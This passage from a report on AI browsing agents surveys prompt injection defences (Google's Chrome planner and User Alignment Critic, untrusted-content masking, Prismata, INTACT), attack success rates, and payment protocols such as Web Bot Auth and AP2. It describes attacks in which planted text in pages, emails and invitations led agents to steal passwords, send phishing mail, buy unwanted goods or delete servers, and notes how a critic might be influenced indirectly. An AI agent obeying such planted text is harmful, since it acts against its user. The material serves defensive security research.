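These defences were designed mainly for prompt injection on honest sites, such as a review containing malicious instructions on a genuine shop's page. A fraudulent shop is harder to guard against, because the agent has to be able to buy from it to do what the user asked.

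### Why the model's own resistance is not enough

Developers train models to ignore instructions in web pages, and publish attack success rates in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. These rates depend heavily on which attacks the tester chooses and whether a single click counts as success. *Prismata* (Villa, Ozdarendeli et al., 2026) tested an agent that used GPT-5.4-mini without any added defence. On simulated websites, the agent interacted with pop-ups containing planted instructions in 64% to 100% of runs, depending on the wording. On WASP, a public set of prompt injection attacks, the attacker succeeded against the same model in only 1 of 42 complete runs.

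A rate for single attempts also understates the risk from a persistent attacker. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $n = 100$, this is about 63%. A system card's figure is therefore hard to interpret unless readers also know how many attempts were made, whether the attacker could adapt, and which safeguards were on.

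Attackers also improve as models do. Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* that the original WASP attacks no longer worked on recent models, so they made the planted text less conspicuous and chose a task that required the agent to read it. The new attacks succeeded in 17% of runs against Claude Sonnet 4, which is now an old model. Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, quotes OpenAI's admission that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

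### Google's design for Chrome

Google published its security design for Chrome's agent in December 2025 in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025). In this design, a Gemini model called the planner reads web pages and chooses each action. Google assumes that hostile text can influence the planner, so components that do not read web pages must approve many of its choices.

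Suppose a user asks the agent to collect ingredients from recipes.example and put them in a basket at grocer.example. The design works as follows:

1. The planner proposes opening recipes.example. A gating function decides whether this origin is relevant to the task, without seeing any page content.
2. If it approves, Chrome adds the origin to one of two sets. The agent can only read pages from "read-only" origins, but can also click and type on "read-writable" ones. Chrome withholds embedded frames from all other origins, which removes many advertisements.
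3. If the planner writes an address itself, a fixed rule allows only known, public addresses. Otherwise, a compromised planner could put private data in an address and send it to an attacker's server.
4. The planner proposes an action, such as clicking "Add to basket" at grocer.example. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, receives metadata about the action and decides whether it serves the user's goal. If the critic vetoes the action, the planner has to find another, and after repeated vetoes it can return control to the user.
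5. Chrome asks the user before the agent opens a site on a fixed list of sensitive ones, such as banks, or signs in with a stored password, which the model cannot read. The agent also tries to pause before a purchase, payment or message.

A classifier also checks every page for prompt injection while the planner works, and can block actions based on a page it considers hostile.

The gating function for new sites is a variant of the critic, so a model decides which sites are relevant. Parker does not give the criteria it uses. If someone posted a comment on recipes.example telling the agent to forward the user's email, the gating function should refuse to add the mail site, and the critic should veto the action. The commenter cannot address either directly because neither reads the comment. However, the metadata the critic receives describes an action the planner chose, so an attacker who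 controls the planner may still be able to influence the critic indirectly.

The origin sets limit leaks between sites but do not eliminate them. The agent may pass data from any site it can read to any site where it can type, so a hostile page on a relevant site could still receive data from another site in the same task. Google's first version also tracked only the read-writable set, unlike the full design. This may explain why Gemini in Chrome could read frames from other origins, as Roesner and Kohlbrenner found in early 2026.

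Google Cloud describes the critic as part of Chrome's auto browse feature. Google runs automated attacks against the agent to test each change, but Parker does not report how often they succeed, so outsiders have to judge the design by its structure and independent tests.

### Zenity's tests of five products

One such test came from Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents. It presented attacks on five products at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. SC Media reports these results:

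| Product | What the researchers got the agent to do |
|---|---|
| Perplexity's Comet | Take over the user's computer; steal the contents of a password manager |
| ChatGPT Atlas | Order an unwanted product on Amazon; make private code public |
| Claude's Chrome extension | Send phishing emails; log in with one-time codes from the user's email |
| Edge with Copilot | Open a malicious site that ran malware |
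| Chrome with Gemini | Delete servers hosted by Amazon Web Services |

Zenity's *Agentic Browsers* describes attacks in which researchers planted text in calendar invitations, emails and social media posts. It reports that ordinary content and expected actions triggered every attack. The demonstrations show what these agents could do once an attack succeeded, but not how often attacks would succeed.

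Chrome did best. The researchers could not get Gemini to interfere with files on the user's computer, and they struggled to make it open a malicious address until they disguised it. But the deleted servers show that an attacker could still cause serious harm through Chrome's agent. SC Media does not explain how the attack got past Google's layers of defence.

Google was also the only one of the five companies to patch every flaw Zenity reported, and it paid the researchers $1,000. Perplexity fixed the flaw that let Comet take over a computer. The other companies replied variously that they could not reproduce flaws, did not think them worth fixing or already knew about them. SecurityWeek reports that Zenity had told Anthropic and OpenAI about its findings in late 2025 and early 2026, and that the flaws remained unpatched.

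By the time of the conference, OpenAI had already decided to retire Atlas. An OpenAI employee announced the decision on 9 July 2026 (Android Authority, 2026). OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* says that Atlas would stop working on 9 August and that its agent features are moving to ChatGPT and the company's coding product, Codex. OpenAI does not mention security flaws as a reason. SC Media calls Atlas "vulnerability-plagued" and says it lasted 20 months, but it lasted less than ten. Fortune's *OpenAI unveils its Atlas web browser in a bid to supplant Google* (2025) reports that it launched on 21 October 2025.

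The earlier results for Atlas therefore no longer describe a current product, and they cannot show whether its successors are safer. OpenAI's new desktop app supports several tabs and account logins, so researchers would need to repeat the tests on it.

### Hiding text the site cannot vouch for

Chrome's planner still reads reviews and comments on the sites it may visit. Untrusted-content masking, a method from Nikolić and colleagues, hides such text from the agent. Site owners label the parts of a page that they cannot vouch for, and software replaces those parts with placeholders. The agent might see "review 1" and "review 2" under a television, but not their text.

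If the agent needs information from a review, it asks a separate "quarantined" model that can read that review. The agent also specifies the type of answer it will accept, which must be a yes or no, a number, a date or an item from a short list. Suppose a review contains instructions for AI assistants to visit a hostile site. If the agent asks "Is this review positive?", the worst result is a wrong "yes" or "no", even if the review completely controls the quarantined model.

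The guarantee prevents masked text from giving the agent new instructions, but the text can still supply false information. In one of the researchers' examples, the user asks the agent to give a colleague access to a project, and the agent uses the quarantined model to identify the colleague's account. An attacker with a similar username might get the model to pick the wrong account. The agent would then follow the user's instruction but give the attacker access.

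The method assumes that the owner is honest and the labels are correct. With correct labels, none of the strengthened WASP attacks succeeded. When the researchers wrongly marked one part of the page as trusted, 6% succeeded, compared with 17% without a defence and 8% with a warning in the agent's prompt. The tests were too small to distinguish 6% from 8%, so one wrong label may remove most of the method's advantage over a warning.

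Few websites carry such labels today, so the researchers had a language model infer them from a page's structure, with all the text removed so that the page could not mislead it. The model missed none of the groups of untrusted elements on Reddit, 5.8% on Booking.com and 8.5% on GitLab, a service for managing software projects. These are good results for an automatic labeller, but a missed group could include a comment that contains an attack.

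On ten invented websites, agents completed about as many ordinary tasks with the defence as without it, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the price. Some GitLab tasks needed free text from a masked part of the page, such as a contributor's name. For these, the user had to approve the quarantined model's answer before the agent could read it.

### Giving the agent only the controls it needs

Prismata also hides untrusted content, but it doesn't require labels from website owners. It disables buttons and links that aren't needed for the task, so an agent buying a bow tie could not change the user's password even if a review contained an instruction to do so.

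Before the agent sees a page, Prismata processes it as follows:

1. A model that sees only the user's task decides which kinds of content the agent needs, such as the site's own text, user posts or advertisements.
2. For each button, link or field, another model decides whether the task requires it. This model sees the control and the page elements that enclose it, but nothing else on the page.
3. A third check works inwards from the outermost element and decides who wrote each part. It fixes each label before looking further inside. If it finds a heading such as "Customer reviews", it treats everything below as user content.
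4. Ordinary software removes the content the agent does not need and makes some of the rest read-only. It also rejects any action on a disabled control.

If $\text{cap}_2$ and $\text{cap}_3$ are the levels of access that steps 2 and 3 allow for a control $e$, the agent gets

$$\text{cap}(e) = \min\big(\text{cap}_2(e), \text{cap}_3(e)\big)$$

A hostile review elsewhere on the page therefore cannot unlock the password settings, because the models that decide on those settings are not given its text. The attacker's text can affect both decisions only if it is among the elements that enclose the control and no earlier clue, such as a heading, marks it as untrusted. Villa and colleagues found this arrangement in 94 (about 0.1%) of 90,408 samples of untrusted content from 5,664 pages. Language models helped annotate the pages, so the figure is an estimate.

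The guarantee covers only what the deciding models read, so they can still misjudge a control even without an attack. Prismata also works only on text, so it doesn't protect against instructions in an image.

In the tests with GPT-5.4-mini, Prismata reduced the average success rate of three pop-up attacks from 85.5% to 0.7%. Agents under attack completed 23.0% of their tasks, up from 4.5%. Without an attack, the completion rate fell from 29.9% to 26.6%, a loss of about one in nine of the tasks the agent could otherwise complete.

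### Deciding on one page element at a time

Iqbal's system, INTACT, is built on the assumption that hostile text will persuade the model, so it limits what the model can then do. It first records where each part of a page came from. Browsers do this poorly. When an advertiser's script adds a button to a shop's page, the browser treats the button as the shop's own. On 1,270 real home pages, this standard method wrongly attributed 58.7% of third-party elements to the site. Chrome's agent would not filter out such a button, because the button is not in a frame.

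INTACT instead records which script created or changed each element. It also labels each element with what HTML allows it to do. For example, a link can open another page, while a plain paragraph cannot do anything.

To plan a task, INTACT selects a section of the page and shows its elements to the model one at a time. The model receives the user's request, the current element and a list of the operations it has already chosen, but not the text of any other element. It decides whether to click the current element, type in it or select an option from it. Ordinary software then checks that the element supports the operation, and asks the user before acting on anything from a third party.

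Suppose a user asks an agent to open Insurer A's quote on a comparison site, and a planted note tells AI assistants to open Insurer B's instead. Even if the model is fully deceived, when it reads the note it can only choose an operation on the note itself, which has nothing to click. When it reaches Insurer B's link, it can no longer see the note.

Iqbal tested this on copies of 1,091 real pages, each with one planted attack. He told the model, gpt-6-luna, to behave like a compromised agent and follow any instructions it found. A conventional planner that read the whole page followed 73.1% of the attacks. With INTACT, 12.8% of the attacks produced a step in the plan, and none of those steps could proceed without the user's approval.

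Of the 140 attacks that got through, 101 led the model to propose clicking a planted "Continue" button, which looked like an ordinary next step when seen alone. None got the model to copy private data from elsewhere on the page into the attacker's field. In 8 attacks, the model proposed clicking a planted note that wasn't clickable, so INTACT would reject the step. If users approved every request, the other 132 would get a click or some typing, which is still less than they could get from an agent that reads the whole page.

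INTACT's protection can disrupt ordinary tasks, but how often is hard to measure. Iqbal reports disruption in 3.7% of tasks, meaning that a model judged the conventional plan suitable and INTACT's unsuitable. But the model reached a verdict on both plans in only 611 of the 1,091 tasks, and the 40 disrupted tasks are 6.5% of those. It also judged the plans without carrying them out. INTACT cannot compare values in different elements, so it is poorly suited to tasks such as finding the cheapest television in a list.

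Planning took a median of 83 seconds, compared with 2.5 seconds for the conventional planner. Iqbal estimates that parallel processing could reduce the 83 seconds to 12.5, but he has not built that version.

| Design | Test | Attacks without it | Attacks with it | Effect on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted-content masking | Strengthened WASP attacks | 17% succeeded | 0% succeeded | Little loss; some tasks need approval |
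| Prismata | Three pop-up attacks | 85.5% succeeded | 0.7% succeeded | Completion fell from 29.9% to 26.6% |
| INTACT | One attack on each of 1,091 pages | 73.1% entered the plan | 12.8% entered the plan, pending approval | 3.7% disrupted, by a model's judgement |

The percentages do not rank the designs, because each team used different attacks, models and definitions of success.

### When the shop itself is dishonest

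All three research designs assume that the site's owner is honest. Nikolić and colleagues justify this by arguing that a malicious site is unsafe to visit anyway, because it can cause harm as soon as it loads. This argument is weak when applied to shopping scams, because a fake shop usually does no harm until someone pays or enters data, so a defence could still intervene after the page has loaded.

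Suppose an agent is asked in general terms to find a television on wheels and reaches the fake ALDI shop described earlier. Untrusted-content masking would hide only the parts of the page that the site's owner had labelled as untrusted, and a fraudster has no reason to label any. The researchers suggest using the method only on a list of trusted domains. That list would not include a new fake shop or most small honest ones, so the agent would have to rely on weaker defences on those sites.

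Prismata would treat the fake shop's text as the site's own and keep the purchase button active, because the user asked for a purchase. It might disable unrelated controls, but the fraudster also writes their labels and could label a download button "Continue to checkout".

INTACT would allow clicks and typing on the shop's own elements without prompting the user. It would prompt the user when the card form came from an outside payment company. It would therefore prompt the user at an honest shop that uses such a company, but not at a fraudulent shop that collects card numbers through its own form.

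Chrome's gating function would probably classify the fake shop as relevant, since it appears to sell what the user wants. The redirect to a second domain would trigger another relevance check, which the store would probably pass for the same reason. The critic would see an attempt to buy a television and approve it. Keeping web content away from the critic protects it from prompt injection, but also prevents it from reading suspicious terms in the fine print.

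These limits would still reduce the damage. A deceived agent in Chrome should not be able to go on to the user's email or bank, because neither site is relevant to buying a television. The fake shop would receive the payment and whatever the agent typed into its forms, but would not gain access to the user's other accounts. The payment would go through unless Chrome's separate scam detection recognised the site or the user refused when the agent paused for confirmation.

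### What a confirmation prompt must show

In Google's purchase example, the agent stops at the payment page and asks the user to complete the final step. This gives the user real control, but they first see the purchase on a page the seller designed. At the fake ALDI shop, they would see the ALDI name, the low price and the invented certifications.

A useful prompt would show what the user needs to decide:

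- the domain that will receive the payment, and the genuine domain of any brand on the page;
- the total price, including delivery and charges the user did not mention;
- whether the payment repeats, and how to cancel it;
- any personal data the agent will send;
- any difference between the purchase and the user's request.

The browser should display these details outside the page, so that the seller cannot alter or imitate them. It should also distinguish facts it has checked, such as the domain, from claims it has copied from the page, such as the shop's name. Ordinary software should fill in as many of the fields as possible, because the agent's model may leave out the condition that matters if it writes the summary after reading a deceptive page.

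Roesner and Kohlbrenner point out that people tire of repeated permission requests. INTACT would interrupt the user on 112 of its 1,091 ordinary tasks. If we assume that one task in 1,000 meets an attack, then in one million tasks INTACT would ask for approval in about 102,600 harmless tasks and 121 attacks. Users would see about 850 requests they should approve for every one they should refuse, and many would stop reading them.

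Better rules would reduce the number of interruptions. Of the 112 interruptions, 58 concerned cookie notices and similar consent dialogs, and 22 concerned secondary domains that belonged to the site itself. If software could handle both safely, 32 tasks would still interrupt the user, and the ratio would fall to about 240 harmless requests per attack. Users could still get into the habit of clicking "approve" at that ratio.

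Neither Iqbal nor Nikolić and colleagues tested whether people refuse the right requests, so their security claims for steps that require approval assume that users do. Chrome can also fail to ask for confirmation. It uses a fixed list to determine which sites count as sensitive, but relies partly on a model to recognise consequential actions, and the model can miss one.

### Checking a purchase against the request

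Software can avoid many unnecessary questions by comparing a purchase with the user's original request. Before the agent visits any site, the software records the permitted sellers, a spending limit and the number of payments. If $D$ is the set of permitted domains, $L$ the limit and $N$ the permitted number of payments, it allows a purchase from domain $d$ at total price $p$ with $n$ payments only if

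$$d \in D, \qquad p \le L, \qquad n \le N$$

If any condition fails, or the software lacks the information to check it, the agent stops and asks the user. Four cases from earlier sections show what this would catch:

| Request | What the site offers | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| A television from ALDI for under $150 | The fake ALDI shop charges $86.53 | Stop: the domain is not aldi.com.au |
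| A television on wheels for under $150 | The same shop and price | Ask: the user did not name a seller |
| An online course for a single payment | The fine print adds $29 a month | Stop, if the software finds the monthly charge |
| A rental for under $200 | A $150 deposit that does not reduce the rent | Passes the three conditions, so the software must also check the payment's purpose |

As the rental case shows, the software also needs to record what each payment is for.

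The domain can come from the browser and the amount from the payment system, which are both more reliable than the shop's text. Conditions such as renewals may appear only in the shop's terms, so a model has to read them. A quarantined model could do this with the kind of restricted answers that Nikolić and colleagues use, responding only to fixed questions such as "Does this payment repeat?" and "How much is the next charge?" The fraudster could still make it give a wrong answer, but could not use the terms to give the agent new instructions. A single-use card number would provide a second barrier if the model missed a renewal.

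None of the three research teams tested this kind of check on a dishonest shop. In ScamWorld, a one-sentence warning sharply reduced deception, which suggests that current models can find many suspicious terms when prompted to look. Running the check just before payment would prompt them to do so without interrupting the rest of the task.

Open-ended requests remain difficult. If the user asks for any cheap television and a fake shop with an invented name offers one at a plausible price, nothing in the request rules out buying it. The agent would have to look for independent evidence about the seller, use a payment method that lets the user recover the money, or let the user choose the shop.

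## Agent identification and signed purchase records

A shop cannot tell from a login cookie and card details whether an agent placed an order or what the user approved. Technology and payment companies are building protocols to supply this information. Web Bot Auth lets a site recognise an agent's requests, and payment protocols such as Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) record what the user authorised.

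### Web Bot Auth step by step

Many agents identify themselves through the easily forged User-Agent header or through published lists of network addresses, which are hard to maintain on rented cloud servers. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, specify a signed alternative. Suppose an agent's developer owns agent.example and the agent visits shop.example:

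1. The developer creates a key pair and publishes the public key in a directory at a fixed path on agent.example.
2. For each request, the agent's software signs the host name shop.example, the directory's address, an identifier for the key, and the signature's creation and expiry times.
3. It sends the request with three extra headers, which contain the signature, a list of what it covers and the directory's address.
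4. The shop downloads the directory over https, or uses a recent copy, and finds the key.
5. If the signature is valid, the shop can attribute the request to that directory and decide whether to allow, slow down or block it.

The signature proves only that someone holding a key from that directory signed the request, although this is often loosely called identifying the agent's operator. Meunier and Major state that it does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. Like a domain-validated certificate, it verifies only control of a domain, so a developer with a bad reputation can abandon one domain and start again on another.

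Someone who obtains a signed request may be able to reuse its signature. A minimal signature covers the host name but not the page or the contents of the request, so a signature from a request to view a television would also be valid, until it expires, on an order sent to the same shop. The recommended maximum lifetime is 24 hours. The signature would not be valid at another site, so a hostile site cannot use the signatures it receives to impersonate the agent at a bank. Agents can limit reuse by also signing the path and a hash of the contents.

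If a thief copies the private key, the developer can only remove the public key from the directory. Sites will keep accepting signatures made with the stolen key until they refresh their copies of the directory.

Web Bot Auth, written by engineers at Cloudflare and Google, is intended to become a standard. As of September 2026, it was still a working-group draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force.

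### How a signature helps a dishonest site

An honest shop can use signatures to admit agents it knows, turn away impostors and tell a developer when its agent misbehaves, but the signatures give the agent no information about the shop.

A dishonest shop can use the same headers to single out agents. Meunier and Major list "Providing different content to bots" as one use of the protocol. A site may have good reasons to do this, such as giving agents a simpler page, but it also makes cloaking aimed at agents easier. The headers identify the agent's developer before the site sends its first page, whereas Kang and colleagues' classifier was still often wrong after three requests. A fraudster who has found a page that deceives one company's agent could show it only to that agent.

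Sites can usually identify an agent from its behaviour eventually, but the agent does not have to identify itself to every unfamiliar site. The protocol lets the agent choose whether to sign a request, so a developer could have it sign only requests to sites with an established record. Honest new shops would then receive unsigned requests, and some might block them. This may be a minor problem for now, since Kang and colleagues cite a finding that only 2% of the 10,000 most popular sites actively block bots. Alternatively, the agent could sign its requests but compare public pages with copies fetched without a signature.

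Signing can also let sites track users if each user's agent has its own key. Meunier and Major recommend keys that represent a company or service instead.

### AP2, from the user's limits to a receipt

Google announced AP2 in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, whose working groups are continuing to standardise it. According to the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the current version is 0.2 and the published code samples simulate the payment companies. AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so they treat the shopping agent as a possible attacker. Ordinary software, not a language model, must obtain the user's approval and check the records.

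These records are called mandates. A checkout mandate covers what the user is buying and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers the payment and goes to the merchant's payment processor and to the credential provider, which is the company that supplies the card or other payment method. A mandate is "open" while it contains only the user's limits, and "closed" once it refers to a particular purchase.

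Suppose a user wants a television for up to $150 and will be asleep when the agent buys it:

1. The agent drafts open mandates with the limits. A screen that runs no language model shows them to the user.
2. The user approves, for instance with a fingerprint, and the software behind the screen signs the mandates. They contain the agent's public key, so only that agent can use them.
3. The agent fills a basket, and the merchant signs a checkout that lists the television and its price of $124.
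4. The agent signs closed mandates for this purchase. Both contain a hash of the merchant's signed checkout, which ties them together.
5. The credential provider compares the payment with the user's limits and issues a payment token for this purchase.
6. The merchant compares the checkout with the user's limits and takes the payment through its processor.
7. The merchant and the processor return signed receipts.

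If the user is present, they approve the finished purchase directly, much as in Secure Payment Confirmation. PayPal says the payment mandate shows card issuers and networks that an agent was involved and whether the user was present.

### Limits that a dishonest merchant can ignore

AP2 can express most of the purchase check described in the previous section, including permitted sellers, a maximum price and a number of payments. But the merchant is responsible for some of these checks, including comparing the basket with the items the user approved, and a fraudulent merchant can skip that comparison. The credential provider receives only a hash of the checkout, so it cannot tell whether the basket contains a television.

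A list of permitted payees in the payment mandate gives better protection, because the credential provider checks it. If the user restricted payment to ALDI, the provider could refuse the fake ALDI shop, as long as the provider checked a reliable merchant identifier. Checking only the name would fail, since the fake shop uses the same one.

These limits are optional. If the mandate contains only a maximum price, any fake shop that charges less will pass.

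The maximum also applies to each payment, not to the total. AP2 forbids an agent from using the same open mandate for several purchases at once, but it lets payment firms choose whether to reject duplicates. If an attacker got around the agent's safeguards and no firm checked for duplicates, three payments of $124 would all pass a $150 limit, for a total of $372.

The documentation also needs correcting before developers rely on it. It defines the maximum price in cents, so $150 would be 15000, but its example uses the value 100.50. If one company wrote a limit in cents and another read it as dollars, the limit would be 100 times too high.

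### Visa's alternative

Visa announced its Trusted Agent Protocol and published the specification in October 2025. The protocol builds on the same kind of signed request as Web Bot Auth. The agent signs the host name, the path and a one-time value, and marks whether it is browsing or paying. The merchant looks up the agent's key in a directory that Visa runs. The agent can also send details that help the merchant recognise the customer and their card.

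Visa's scheme adds a company that vouches for agents, while Web Bot Auth leaves each site to decide which agents to trust. Unlike AP2, Visa's scheme does not include a checkout signed by the merchant, so on its own it gives a bank less evidence of what the customer agreed to buy. Merchants may find it easier to adopt, however, because it adds signed data to an otherwise ordinary purchase.

### What binds the merchant

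| Signed record | Who signs it | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth request | The agent's software | A key from the named directory signed a request to this site |
| Open mandate | The user's approval software or the agent's provider | The limits the user approved, if that software is trustworthy |
| Closed mandate, user absent | The agent | The agent chose this purchase under those limits |
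| Checkout | The merchant | What the merchant offered, and at what price |
| Checkout receipt | The merchant | The merchant accepted or rejected the order |
| Payment receipt | The payment processor | The payment succeeded or failed |

Only the signed checkout commits the merchant to an offer. AP2's documentation describes the merchant's signature as a signal that the merchant will fulfil the order. In one example, the checkout includes the product's title, the price, "Standard Shipping" and "30-day returns". But AP2 leaves the checkout's contents to other protocols, so it does not require a full description, a delivery date or renewal terms. Claims that appear only on the product page are unsigned.

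A checkout may also link to the merchant's terms instead of including them. The signature then covers the link but not the terms themselves, and the merchant can change them after the sale.

A fake shop can sign a promise to deliver a television and never deliver it. The signature helps afterwards, because the shop cannot deny the offer or replace it with a harmless version, as a cloaked site can do with its pages. But it does not ensure a refund. For that, a payment firm would have to hold the money until delivery, or a rule would have to make another party repay the buyer. AP2 provides for neither. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* allows the signed records to be used as evidence in a dispute, but does not cover how disputes are resolved or how long firms must keep the records.

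### A dispute over $124

Suppose the user approved up to $150, the agent paid $124 and the television never arrived. The user complains to their card's issuing bank, which here is also the credential provider.

The bank can use the payment mandates to decide whether the user authorised the payment. It checks the signatures, confirms that $124 is within the limit, and looks for the merchant on any list of permitted payees. If everything matches, the user will probably lose a claim that the payment was unauthorised. They should instead claim that the goods did not arrive, which the mandates do not disprove.

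For this claim, the bank needs to know what the merchant promised. The merchant may refuse to hand over the signed checkout, but the agent should have a copy. If $c$ is that copy and $H$ is the hash function, the bank checks that

$$H(c) = h_{\text{checkout}} = h_{\text{payment}}$$

where the other two values are the hashes stored in the closed checkout and payment mandates. If all three match, the agent's copy is the checkout that the payment was for. This works only if the agent's developer has kept the records exactly as they were, because any change to the copy changes its hash. UCP, a shopping protocol that can carry AP2 mandates, prescribes a standard format for this reason, since firms may need to verify a mandate months later.

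| Question | Evidence | Result in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Did the user permit the payment? | Open and closed payment mandates | Yes, if the payee was permitted |
| What did the merchant offer? | Signed checkout | A television for $124 |
| Did the merchant accept the order? | Checkout receipt | Yes |
| Did the money go through? | Payment receipt | Yes |
| Did the television arrive? | None in AP2; a carrier's delivery record, the user's statement | No sign that it did |

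AP2's receipts record the order and the payment but not the delivery. An honest merchant could answer a complaint of non-delivery with a carrier's record that shows the user's address.

### Who bears the loss

AP2 is meant to give payment networks evidence for assigning liability, but it does not assign it. The outcome depends mainly on how the agent paid:

- **US credit card.** Federal rules treat goods that were not delivered as agreed as a billing error, even if the customer authorised the charge. A user who reports the problem in time has a strong claim to a refund. The card issuer can normally recover the money from the merchant's bank, which then tries to recover it from the merchant. If the shop has vanished, the merchant's bank or payment processor may bear the loss.
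- **US debit card.** The federal rules on errors in electronic transfers do not cover non-delivery. The user has to rely on the card network's dispute rules or the bank's own policy.
- **UK bank transfer.** The refund scheme described earlier covers a buyer whom a fraudster deceived, but not an ordinary dispute with a genuine seller. The bank may also deduct up to £100 from a claim, which could be all of a $124 loss.
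- **Cryptocurrency.** AP2 supports it, but the user usually cannot reverse the payment and will probably bear the loss.

The agent's developer does not automatically pay in any of these cases. A user would have a better argument against the developer if the agent had exceeded the limit or concealed a warning. Here the agent did what the mandate allowed, and a seller who intended to deliver nothing could have shown it an ordinary checkout.

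If the payment had been $160, the credential provider should have refused it, and its own records would show that it had not. The user would then have good grounds to argue that the payment was unauthorised.

The legal position is least clear when there is no mandate, for example because the user just gave the agent a card number. The test under US credit card rules is whether the person who used the card had actual, implied or apparent authority to do so. It is unsettled how that test applies to software that misunderstood its instructions. Without a record of those instructions, the user and the bank may also disagree about what the agent was supposed to buy.
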